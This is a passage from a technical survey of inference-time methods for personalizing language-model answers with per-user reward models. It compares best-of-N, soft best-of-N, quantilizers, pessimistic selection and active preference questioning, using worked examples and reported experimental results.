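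On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best. This is good evidence that the reward model was misleading there, but favoring typical answers may work poorly for personalization. Typical solutions to a mathematics problem are often correct, and they follow the required format, which the wrong solution in the example did not. A user with unusual tastes may want answers that the reference model rarely writes. The penalty, which is the same for every user, would push her answers toward the average. It could still exclude an answer like "Rest it.", which is rare among ordinary responses to a medical question.

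### A test in which the penalty didn't help

Zhang and He tested penalizing uncertainty in their probabilistic per-user reward models by subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from each headline's score before selecting one. They also tried adding that multiple, and discarding the candidates with the highest variance. The table shows the average ROUGE score of the selected headlines, compared with 0.129 for a random candidate.

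| Selection rule | N = 5 | N = 15 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score alone | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| Minus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| Minus 1 | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.175 |
| Minus 2 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.169 |
| Plus 1 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Plus 2 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.174 |
| Discard the most uncertain 10% | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.173 |

No penalty improved on choosing by predicted score alone. The smallest penalty made almost no difference, but subtracting two standard deviations lost a fifth of the gain over a random candidate at N = 30. The loss grew with N, whereas a penalty that counteracts overoptimization should become more useful as N grows. Subtracting the standard deviation also did slightly more harm than adding it, so the headlines with uncertain scores were not, on the whole, more overrated than the others.

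Zhang and He suggest that the variances are poorly calibrated for selection, but elsewhere in the paper they call them well calibrated because the variance and the actual error had a rank correlation of 0.73. Both statements could be true if the variances, like the deterministic models' scores, distinguish well between articles but are little help in identifying which of several headlines for the same article has the wrong score.

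Their other explanation is that the best candidates have low or nearly equal variances. If the variances were exactly equal, subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation would leave the ranking unchanged. Nearly equal variances can explain why subtracting half a standard deviation had so little effect, but not the loss from subtracting two, which must have moved worse headlines ahead of better ones.

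The predicted variance may also be the wrong kind of uncertainty to penalize. The training loss trains the model to estimate how widely ROUGE scores scatter around its predictions, including scatter that no amount of data would remove. A headline's ROUGE score can be unpredictable because the user might have worded the headline in many ways. As with an inconsistent user, this unpredictability is no reason to pick a headline with a lower expected score.

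There was also less overoptimization for the penalties to correct here than in the experiments where they worked. Yu and colleagues started from a reward model whose selections became much worse by N = 512, and Coste and colleagues searched thousands of candidates. Zhang and He used their best reward models, trained on full histories, and their results were still improving at N = 30. With a tenth of the history, the ROUGE score stopped rising after about five candidates, so a penalty could have helped more there, but they didn't test one.

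## Limiting how far selection departs from the original model

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the program can identify which candidates have unreliable scores. Other methods don't need an error estimate for each candidate. They limit how much selection can raise any answer's probability above what it was under the reference model.

### Capping N and softening the choice

The simplest way to limit the departure is to cap N, the number of candidates that best-of-N chooses from. An answer with probability p under the reference model has at most an Np chance of appearing among N candidates, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as probable. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers is as curt as "Rest it." and such answers always score highest. The user will see one about 1% of the time with N = 10, but 63% of the time with N = 1,000.

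Developers usually tune the number of candidates, N, once and use it for every prompt, as Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) point out in *ABoN*. Their alternative draws a few candidates for each prompt, estimates how much the top score would rise with more, and uses the remaining computation where the expected rise is largest. This is efficient if the scores are right. But it measures the benefit in estimated reward, so it also draws the most candidates for prompts where errors make the scores vary most.

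Soft best-of-N instead limits the search by picking candidates at random, with probabilities that depend on their estimated rewards. Suppose five candidate answers to the sprained-ankle question, A to E, have estimated rewards of 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0, and true rewards of −1, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Answer A is "Rest it."

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | E | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
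| 0 (plain best-of-N) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 1% | 0% | −0.09 |
| 1 | 46% | 28% | 17% | 6% | 2% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 34% | 26% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 23% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 17% | 0.24 |

A temperature of 2 gives the best average in the table, but A is still the most likely pick at every temperature because softening can't reverse the order of the scores. It only makes the mistake less frequent. If the true rewards had equalled the estimates, a temperature of 2 would have lowered the average from 3 to 2.19.

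At a fixed temperature, the strength of the search levels off as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the method's output distribution approaches the target distribution of reward-guided decoding, with w equal to 1 divided by the temperature, and that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an early version of this idea, the *quantilizer*, for a 2016 workshop. She was concerned that an artificial agent might pursue an incomplete goal in extreme ways. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might describe what a person would likely do.

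*New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the main guarantee. Picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. This is because picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as probable. The guarantee holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the utility function omits. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit.

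For a language model, the base distribution is the reference model's output distribution. Best-of-10 sampling and a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of outputs can each make an output at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the quantilizer averages 1.75, so the quantilizer gets more estimated reward at the same worst-case risk.

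The earlier user who likes brevity up to a point, with a true reward of s − 0.25s², shows how the limits compare:

| Selection rule | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.12 |
| Best of 30 | 2.04 | 0.94 |
| Soft best of 10,000, temperature 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Random pick from the top 5% of 10,000 | 2.06 | 0.96 |

The last three rules have nearly the same estimated reward. Soft best-of-N does worst of the three because its picks vary most in length, and a far too short answer hurts this user more than a slightly better one helps her.

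The guarantee depends on how often the base distribution produces harmful answers. If 2% of ordinary answers are harmful, a pick from the top 10% could be harmful 20% of the time. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the limits multiply. If each choice can make an option at most 10 times as probable, ten successive choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as probable. For the same reason, limiting each token only weakly limits the whole answer.

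*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect few errors in the reward for ordinary actions. A person specifying a reward may forget some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument applies only partly to a user who has made ten choices. She has seen 20 answers, which gives a 64% chance that she has seen a fault affecting one answer in 20, but only a 2% chance for a fault affecting one in 1,000.

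### When the true reward must eventually fall

Ideally, N should be capped at the value where the true reward of the selected response peaks. Khalaf and colleagues relate this peak to how true reward changes as estimated reward rises. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly selects responses from the very top of the ranking by estimated reward, so if true reward is falling there, the true reward of the selected response must eventually fall too.

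They distinguish four cases:

| True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top | As the search gets stronger, the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | declines from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues overstate their result when they say that no other pattern can occur, because the curve has at most one turning point. In the earlier example with rare formatting errors, the true reward rose, fell and rose again. Their claim holds for best-of-N if the average true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. The bottom of the ranking also matters less than it appears to from the table. A search starts at N = 1, where every position counts equally, so a rise confined to the worst few percent of answers wouldn't produce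 an initial gain.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both estimated and true rewards. It converts each estimated reward to a position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1, and looks for the N at which

the average of (true reward) × (1 + N ln u), taken over best-of-N's selections, is zero.

This average is proportional to the rate at which the true reward changes with N. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive for positions above e^(−1/N) and negative below it. For N = 30 this threshold is 0.967, so the top 3.3% of answers get positive weight and the rest get negative weight. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune fixes N and searches for the temperature at which true reward and position are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

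Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. It closely approximates the target distribution of reward-guided decoding and has only one setting, the average number of candidates. It doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, so the average also needs tuning.

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with scores altered so that the ranking was wrong only in the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the best temperature achieved roughly 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N. In another experiment, which used a gold reward model, small proxy reward models scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With a well-chosen temperature, soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward, and the reward did not fall afterward. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting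 was to ignore the proxy.

### Could one user supply the data?

HedgeTune requires true rewards for answers near the top of the ranking. To choose between 30 and 300 candidates, a service has to know how much the user likes answers in the top 3% and the top 0.3%. Ten randomly chosen answers have only about a 10% chance of including one from the top 1%. The service could instead generate many candidates, rank them itself, and show the user only the highest-scoring ones.

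Even so, one person makes too few judgments to compare search sizes reliably. Suppose a user compares the best of 10 responses with the best of 100 on a series of prompts, and in the long run she would prefer the smaller search's answer 60% of the time. She would need to make about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Two hundred users could supply one comparison each, but the result would describe the average user rather than this one.

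Khalaf and colleagues suggest tuning once with a language model or a stronger reward model as the judge. This is reasonable for qualities that everyone values, but judging by one person's taste requires information about what she likes, and the original problem is that her few choices provide little of it.

### Coverage and the cost of a large N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what a search can guarantee when little is known about the errors. They assume only a bound on the average squared error over the reference model's answers:

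ε² = average of (estimated reward − true reward)².

They compare the search with a target distribution of good answers. The target's *coverage* measures how easily the reference model produces such answers:

C = average of p_target(y)/p_reference(y), taken over the target's answers y.

A lower C means better coverage. If the target returns only the best 5% of ordinary answers, it makes each of them 20 times as probable, so C = 20.

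Huang and colleagues prove that no search method can guarantee an average true reward closer than √(Cε²)/4 to the target's. All the error could lie in the best 5% of answers, where the mean squared error would be 20ε² and a typical error about 4.5ε.

For best-of-N, they bound the shortfall, up to a constant factor, by

R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N,

where R is the range of possible rewards. The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because best-of-N can make badly scored answers up to N times as probable. If all the error lies in one answer in N, each of those errors has a size of ε√N, and best-of-N will often pick such an answer. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in the worst case.

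Even with the best N, best-of-N's guaranteed bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's bound shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε were 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best-of-N bound would be ten times larger, ignoring constants and coverage. Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method if the largest ratio p_target(y)/p_reference(y) is small, as well as the average ratio. This is true of the target that returns the best 5% of responses, because the ratio is 20 for every response it returns.

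### InferenceTimePessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of computation from the strength of the search. It gives each answer the weight

max(0, estimated reward − t)/η,

where η controls caution and t is a cutoff. (Huang and colleagues write β and λ for these, which have other meanings here.) The program then works as follows:

1. It draws N candidates from the reference model and scores them.
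2. It finds the cutoff t at which the candidates' average weight is 1. A smaller η gives a higher cutoff and a stronger search.
3. It draws new candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. It returns the first one it accepts. If it rejects N in a row, it returns one further draw.

For the five candidates above and η = 1, the cutoff is 0.875 and the weights are 2.125, 1.625, 1.125, 0.125 and 0. If the program keeps drawing from these five, it returns A 42.5% of the time, B 32.5%, C 22.5% and D 2.5%. The average true reward is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the best soft best-of-N setting in the table. Most of the improvement comes from never picking E and rarely picking D. The method is no better at detecting that A's score is wrong.

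The pessimism comes from limiting the selected answers' own coverage value C. By the argument about the best 5%, the average error among selected answers can't exceed about √(Cε²), wherever the errors lie. Keeping C low therefore limits the damage without identifying any particular error. With enough candidates, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + ηC + ε²/η,

where C is again the target's coverage. Setting η to ε/√C makes the three terms equal, so the guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant. Further candidates can't push the result below this guarantee, although it may still decline if it was better than guaranteed at a smaller N.

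Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to unselected answers. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates. For each set of questions, the weakest and strongest reward models are those that led to the lowest and highest accuracy.

| Questions and reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
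|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, weakest reward model | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, strongest | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, weakest | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, strongest | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| MATH, weakest | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH, strongest | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The new method helped most clearly on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, which was about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers chose the best η for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the methods performed similarly because answers were either right or wrong. The ideal target then returns any correct answer, and its average and largest ratios are equal. When these ratios are equal, a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

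### The error bound after ten choices

The bound on ε² is an assumption, and the bound would be weak for a single user. With six base functions, the earlier formula gives a correlation of 0.65 between estimated and true rewards after ten choices. Even with the best possible scaling of the estimate, the squared error is 1 − 0.65², or about 0.58, times the true reward's variance.

For the target that returns the best 5% of answers, √(Cε²) is √(20 × 0.58), or 3.4 standard deviations. A perfect search for those answers gains only 2.06 standard deviations over a random answer, so the guarantee allows a result worse than not searching. If the guarantee's unspecified constant were 1, it would start to rule this out after about 50 choices.

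The guarantee is this weak because it has to hold even when the errors fall where they do the most harm. In the linear case, where the errors come only from noisy user weights, picking from the top 5% by estimated reward still gains 1.34 (0.65 × 2.06). The program also can't measure ε for a particular user, so it can't set η as the theory prescribes.

### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They judge a search by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is better than a random answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half. They judge the estimated reward by its pairwise error, the share of random answer pairs that it orders differently from the true reward.

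Sriraman and Block prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall in win rate smaller than about the lowest value of Mδ + E(M) over all M, where δ is the pairwise error and E(M) is the share of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. For the target that returns the best 5%, E(M) is zero once M reaches 20. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

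A large N still leads to reward hacking, because best-of-N's bound contains a term that grows in proportion to Nδ. Their remedy is to rank N candidates and pick one at random from the top N/M, keeping M fixed as N grows. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't describe it that way. Its shortfall is at most a constant times

E(M) + Mδ + 1/N.

Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. The rule is easier to implement than InferenceTimePessimism, but M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need to raise N safely. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

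This guarantee is also too weak for a user with ten choices. A correlation of 0.65 implies a pairwise error δ of about 27%, so the bound Mδ exceeds 1 once M reaches 4. The bound is then uninformative, because no win rate can fall short by more than 1. In the linear case, an answer picked from the top 5% by estimated reward would actually beat a random answer about 85% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a perfect estimate.

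### Why the two analyses disagree

The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of success. Suppose a search returns an answer whose reward is 1 higher than usual in 99% of cases and 200 lower in the other 1%. Its win rate is about 99%, but its average reward is about 1 lower than without the search. Huang and colleagues' worst cases for best-of-N depend on large errors in rare answers, which can greatly change the average reward while barely affecting the win rate.

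The papers also make different assumptions about the error in the estimated reward. Tripling every score leaves best-of-N's picks and the pairwise error unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Conversely, an estimate with a tiny squared error can misorder many pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. Sriraman and Block argue that pairwise error suits reward models better because developers train them on comparisons. They also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their rule when measured by win rate.

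A user's choices show which answer she prefers, but only roughly how much she prefers it. The win-rate analysis is therefore closer to the data a personalization program has. But if one terrible answer would make her stop using the service, a high win rate is not enough, and Huang and colleagues' measure is more relevant. Both papers find that best-of-N can get worse when N is too large, but is nearly optimal with a well-chosen N when answers are simply right or wrong.

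### What smoothing does to the guarantees

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, apply a similar analysis to soft best-of-N. They define overoptimization as any error in the estimated reward, whether or not further search does harm.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, they show that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N is at most

ln[N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−R/temperature))].

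For R = 3, a temperature of 1 and N = 1,000, the bound is 3.0, about half the 5.9 for plain best-of-N. The bound never exceeds R divided by the temperature, however large N is.

For plain best-of-N, their bound on the shortfall in true reward depends on the largest error in any possible answer's score. Softening replaces this error with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, but it also adds up to the temperature times ln C to the bound, or about 1.5 when C = 20 and the temperature is 0.5. Softening therefore has the better guarantee when a few errors are much larger than the rest, and plain best-of-N has the better one when the scores are exact. These are upper bounds, so a lower one doesn't prove that a method performs better in practice.

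Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, on prompts from a dataset built to expose safety problems. Another language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the selection reduced the decline.

### Setting the limit by the number of choices

Whether a service should allow a larger N as a user makes more choices depends on what is wrong with the estimated reward. If the only error is noise in the user weights and the correlation is positive, any limit on N reduces the true reward, even after only ten choices.

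Now suppose high scores go with a fault that every user dislikes, such as padding that the base functions wrongly reward. Let z be the estimated reward in standard deviations, and let the fault lower the true reward by 0.25z². Compare this with the user who dislikes answers that are too short, assuming the correlation applies to how well z tracks brevity. With six base functions, the best N would be:

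| Source of the fall | After 10 choices | After 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| A fault shared by all users | about 8 | about 18 |
| The user's own limit on brevity | about 650 | about 70 |

In the first case, better weights increase the benefit of further search relative to the harm from the fault. In the second, poor weights make the program also select for traits she doesn't care about, so its picks are less extreme in length and it takes more candidates to overshoot.

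A service with only ten choices from a user usually can't tell which case applies. In this model, a random answer has an average true reward of −0.25 in both cases. Searching 10 candidates raises it to 0.32 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Searching 650 lowers it to −0.43 in the first case but raises it to 0.84 in the second. Limiting the search to between 10 and 30 candidates therefore gives up some possible gain but avoids the worst result.

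Soft best-of-N can start with weak selection and strengthen it as k grows, without a separate rule. In the earlier brevity example with β = 1, the fitted weight is 0.40 after one pick of the shorter answer, 1.18 after five in a row and 2.13 after twenty. At a temperature of 1, these weights make a candidate that is shorter by 1 but otherwise equal 1.5, 3.3 and 8.4 times as likely to be selected. Selection doesn't strengthen this way in Drift or LoRe, which fix the total size of the user weights, or in plain best-of-N, which ignores their size.

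These suggestions are inferences from simplified models. None of the papers on caps, softening or pessimism discussed here tested its method on rewards fitted to individual users. The closest evidence is Zhang and He's experiment with shortened histories. The best N rose with the amount of data, but the declines at larger N could be due to chance. A direct test would take users with long histories, fit a reward to only ten of each user's choices, and ask those users to compare answers from searches of different sizes.

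## Asking the user more questions instead of searching harder

Limiting the search reduces the harm from a poor estimate of the user's reward but doesn't improve the estimate. Asking the user to make more choices does, and a better estimate improves every later answer.

### What one more choice is worth

In the linear case, best-of-N's gain over a random candidate is ρ·m(N), where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true rewards. More user choices raise ρ, while more candidates raise m(N), which grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N). The table shows the gain in standard deviations of the true reward, under the earlier assumptions of six base functions, pairs of random candidates, and true weights of length 1.

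| Choices k | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.93 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 2.80 |

A service that has 40 choices from a user and searches 100 candidates does slightly better than one that has 10 choices and searches 1,000. Going from 10 choices to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 candidates to 400.

An eleventh choice raises ρ from 0.649 to 0.667, which increases the gain by 2.7% for any number of candidates N. Getting the same increase by searching harder would take about 1 extra candidate when N is 10, 20 when N is 100, and 350 when N is 1,000. The service would also have to generate those extra candidates for every prompt, while the user's choice continues to help on later prompts.

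The benefit of further choices is limited because ρ can't exceed 1. After 40 choices, perfect knowledge of the weights would add only another 16%, or less if the base functions miss something the user cares about.

### How PReF selects its questions

The table assumes random pairs, but a program can choose pairs that tell it more. Let d be the difference between two answers' base function scores. Shenfeld and colleagues rate a possible question by how far the predicted reward difference λ̂·d could be from the truth, considering all the weights that her choices leave plausible. This is proportional to

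√(dᵀH⁻¹d),

where H is the matrix that earlier gave the variance of a score. PReF asks about the pair with the highest value.

The most informative pair of answers to ask about is not necessarily the one whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50. If many choices have shown that a user is indifferent to humour, the program predicts a 50% chance of the user choosing either of two answers that differ only in humour, but asking about them would provide almost no new information.

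The earlier user picked the shorter answer in five pairs that were equally formal. With β = 1, H is 1.90 for brevity and 1 for formality. For a pair that differs by 1 in a single trait, dᵀH⁻¹d is 0.53 if the trait is brevity and 1 if it is formality. Formality has the larger value, so PReF would show her two answers of equal length, one formal and one casual. She dislikes formal answers and picks the casual one. This choice lowers the value for formality only to 0.81, which is still above 0.53, so PReF would show her another pair that differs in formality.

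After the user picks the more casual answer three times, the fitted weight on formality is −0.88. Candidate A (brevity 2, formality 1.5) now scores 1.04 and candidate B (brevity 1, formality 0) scores 1.18, so the program chooses B, which the user prefers. If she had instead picked the shorter answer three more times, A would still have scored higher than B. Generating more candidates would not have changed that order either.

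In a test with simulated users, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The formula for ρ gives a correlation of 0.72 for 15 random choices and 0.86 for 40, so selecting the questions would raise the gain from best-of-N by about a fifth. PReF also selected the 15 questions it used to learn each volunteer's preferences in the human study, but no comparison group got random questions, so the study doesn't show how much the selection helped real people.

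### Why uncertainty is useful in a question but not in an answer

Before the user answered questions about formality, candidate A's score was very uncertain. An uncertainty penalty would have rejected both A and an equally short casual answer that she would have loved. Asking her showed which of the two she would like.

If a program asks the user to choose between two answers and the uncertain one turns out to be bad, she picks the other, and the program learns something that improves its later answers. If the program returns the uncertain answer as its final one, she ends up with a bad answer. A program can therefore add a bonus for uncertainty when it chooses questions, and ignore or penalize uncertainty when it chooses the final answer.

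### T-POP: asking while decoding

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into reward-guided decoding. The program writes two answers to each prompt, token by token. For the first answer, it chooses the token with the highest score, which is the language model's probability plus w times the estimated reward. For the second, the score also includes a bonus that is larger when the token would make the two answers differ in ways that earlier pairs haven't tested. The user picks one of the finished answers, and the program retrains a small reward network on all her choices so far. Once she stops giving feedback, it writes only the first kind of answer.

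GPT-4o simulated users who each wanted one quality, such as conciseness. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. In one test of conciseness, the average score was 0.39 without steering, 0.56 after 5 choices, 0.63 after 10 and 0.66 at the end. Scores generally peaked after 40 to 60 choices and then stayed level or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues say may be due to overfitting.

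The choice of pairs made a large difference. After 20 choices, the score was 0.64 with the uncertainty bonus, 0.53 with a bonus for tokens that the language model was unsure about, and 0.51 when the second answer was a random one from the language model. Uncertainty about the next word is evidently a poor guide to what the program still has to learn about the user.

Qu and colleagues also varied the reward weight w for three language models. ArmoRM's score improved sharply between 0 and 0.1, was highest at 1.0, and was clearly lower at 2.0 and 5.0. These weights aren't comparable with the earlier ones because T-POP's formula adds the reward to a token's probability instead of its log-probability. Qu and colleagues call the decline reward hacking and suggest that a large weight sacrifices coherence. But ArmoRM's score could also decline because of the over-steering described earlier, in which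 the estimated reward falls too, so the decline alone doesn't show which occurred. The test also didn't vary the number of choices, so it doesn't show whether a user who has made only five choices needs a smaller weight.

In another test, they reversed some of a simulated user's 100 choices:

| Choices reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 |
| 37 | 0.649 |
| 49 | 0.610 |
| 89 | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward network | 0.451 |

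Qu and colleagues conclude that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, but this test is weak evidence for that. With 49 of 100 choices reversed, the choices contain almost no information about what the user wants, yet T-POP kept about three quarters of its advantage over the untrained network. With 89 reversed, it should have learned to avoid conciseness, but it still scored higher than the untrained network. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than correct choices, so it is also unclear how much of the rise from 0.39 to 0.66 came from learning the user's taste.

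### UserAlign: asking about the answers it may return

PReF and T-POP learn a reward that they then apply to new answers. *UserAlign*, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, instead asks the user about the candidates themselves. It looks for the best answer in its fixed pool, a task known as best-arm identification. It works as follows:

1. It fits the user weights to her choices so far. The answer with the highest estimated reward becomes the favourite.
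2. It considers all the weights that her choices still allow, and finds the answer that could beat the favourite by the widest margin. This answer becomes the challenger.
3. If that margin is no larger than a threshold ε, it returns the favourite. Otherwise, it asks her to compare the two and starts again.

The reliability of her choices determines which weights they still allow. One version assumes Bradley-Terry noise, so a single choice never rules out any weights completely. It guarantees that, with high probability, the returned answer is within ε of the best, but with ε = 0 it hadn't finished after 199 questions in any of four simulated tests. The practical version treats every choice as error-free and discards all weights that contradict any choice. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a short session on one task, where users typically have clear and stable preferences.

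The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, preferred the selected answer to the model's ordinary one. UserAlign used the practical version with ε = 0. The last column shows results for a reward fitted to 20 random pairs, or 50 for images.

| Task | Pool size | Questions UserAlign asked | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19 | 99% | 90% |
| Travel | 20 | 21 | 100% | 85% |
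| Mixed questions | 20 | 21 | 96% | 82% |
| Images | 40 | 49 | 95% | 84% |

If a user's choices never contradict one another, a knockout tournament finds the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39, without any reward model. So UserAlign saves no questions if it runs to the end. It is more useful for finding a good answer early. With a looser threshold, it stopped after about two questions on the food task and still won 85% of comparisons. UserAlign is also the method that won 97% after 20 choices in the earlier test with a pool of 1,000, where a knockout would have taken 999 comparisons.

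The advantage was smaller with real people. When participants followed their own tastes, they preferred UserAlign's food answers to the ordinary ones 79% of the time after 5 questions and 86% after 10, 6 and 9 percentage points more than with random pairs. For images, they preferred UserAlign's results 80% of the time after 10 questions and 82% after 20, only about 2 and 3 points more than with random pairs. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the image differences could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when participants played an assigned persona. After 10 questions about food, for example, they preferred UserAlign's answers 89% of the time, compared with 78% for random pairs.

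### Which errors UserAlign avoids

In the sprained-ankle case, "Rest it." has a high score, so UserAlign would make it the favourite and show it to the user next to a challenger. She would reject it, and UserAlign would discard all the weights that rank it above the challenger. An answer with an inflated score usually has to win such comparisons before UserAlign returns it, whether the inflation comes from noisy weights, a missing trait or text unlike anything the user has judged.

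The example of a user who likes brevity up to a point shows why such questions are informative. Suppose the program shows her one answer with a brevity of 3.24, the average for the shortest of 1,000 answers, and another with a brevity of 2, the level she likes best. The linear reward predicts that she will pick the longer answer 22% of the time, but she would pick it 60% of the time. A few such questions could reveal an error that would not show up in hundreds of ordinary ones.

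Asking more questions makes the method more sensitive to the user's mistakes. A single wrong pick can permanently rule out her true weights, and a user who picks the better answer 95% of the time has only a 38% chance of making 19 picks without an error. Most mistakes will probably be between answers she likes about equally, so they will do little harm.

### When question selection matters less

Two other studies found little benefit from choosing which questions to ask. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) ask users directly about up to 15 criteria, such as whether they want a conversational tone. Their method, CAPE, learns from other users which preferences tend to occur together. Five selected questions worked as well as six random ones. Knowing which preferences tend to occur together mattered much more. Without that knowledge,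 asking more questions hardly improved on using the average user's preferences.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) also measures how far the answers shown to users fall short while the program learns. Each simulated student asks a tutor 24 questions and, for each one, chooses between answers in two of six teaching styles. The program, CODuel, can show a less promising pair if the student's choice is expected to improve later answers. In development tests, this reduced the total shortfall by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two most promising styles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing what CODuel had learned from earlier students increased the shortfall by about 30%.

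These results may differ from those of PReF and T-POP because CAPE and CODuel start with a detailed estimate of what users tend to want. PReF starts a new user's weights at zero, and T-POP starts with an untrained network, so both can gain more from well-chosen questions.

### Patience, changing tastes and single prompts

Few users will answer as many questions as a program could use. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis who compared settings for an assistive robot completed about 41 comparisons before a 30-minute limit and suffered severe fatigue. UserAlign's sessions, with 10 or 20 comparisons and a short evaluation, took 7.5 minutes on average, but the participants were paid.

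Some informative questions are hard to answer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues point out in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that people give unreliable answers when two options are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the first problem but not the second, because it assumes only the difference in reward affects how reliable a choice is. PReF's selection rule relies on the same assumption.

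Preferences can also change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. When they had first called one answer only "slightly better", their second judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers left those pairs out of their model tests. If a user's taste drifts, old choices become misleading and a larger k no longer guarantees a better estimate. Puech and colleagues offer no guarantee for this case. They do allow the preferred style to depend on the question, since a student may want a proof for a definition but numbered steps for a calculation.

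Another limitation of UserAlign is that it starts from scratch with every prompt. Ten choices about what to cook tonight don't help it answer tomorrow's question about travel. An extra choice is worth hundreds of candidates when it also improves later answers, but UserAlign uses each choice for only one prompt. Making ten comparisons may be reasonable for someone planning a holiday, but not for someone who has just sprained her ankle and needs an answer quickly.
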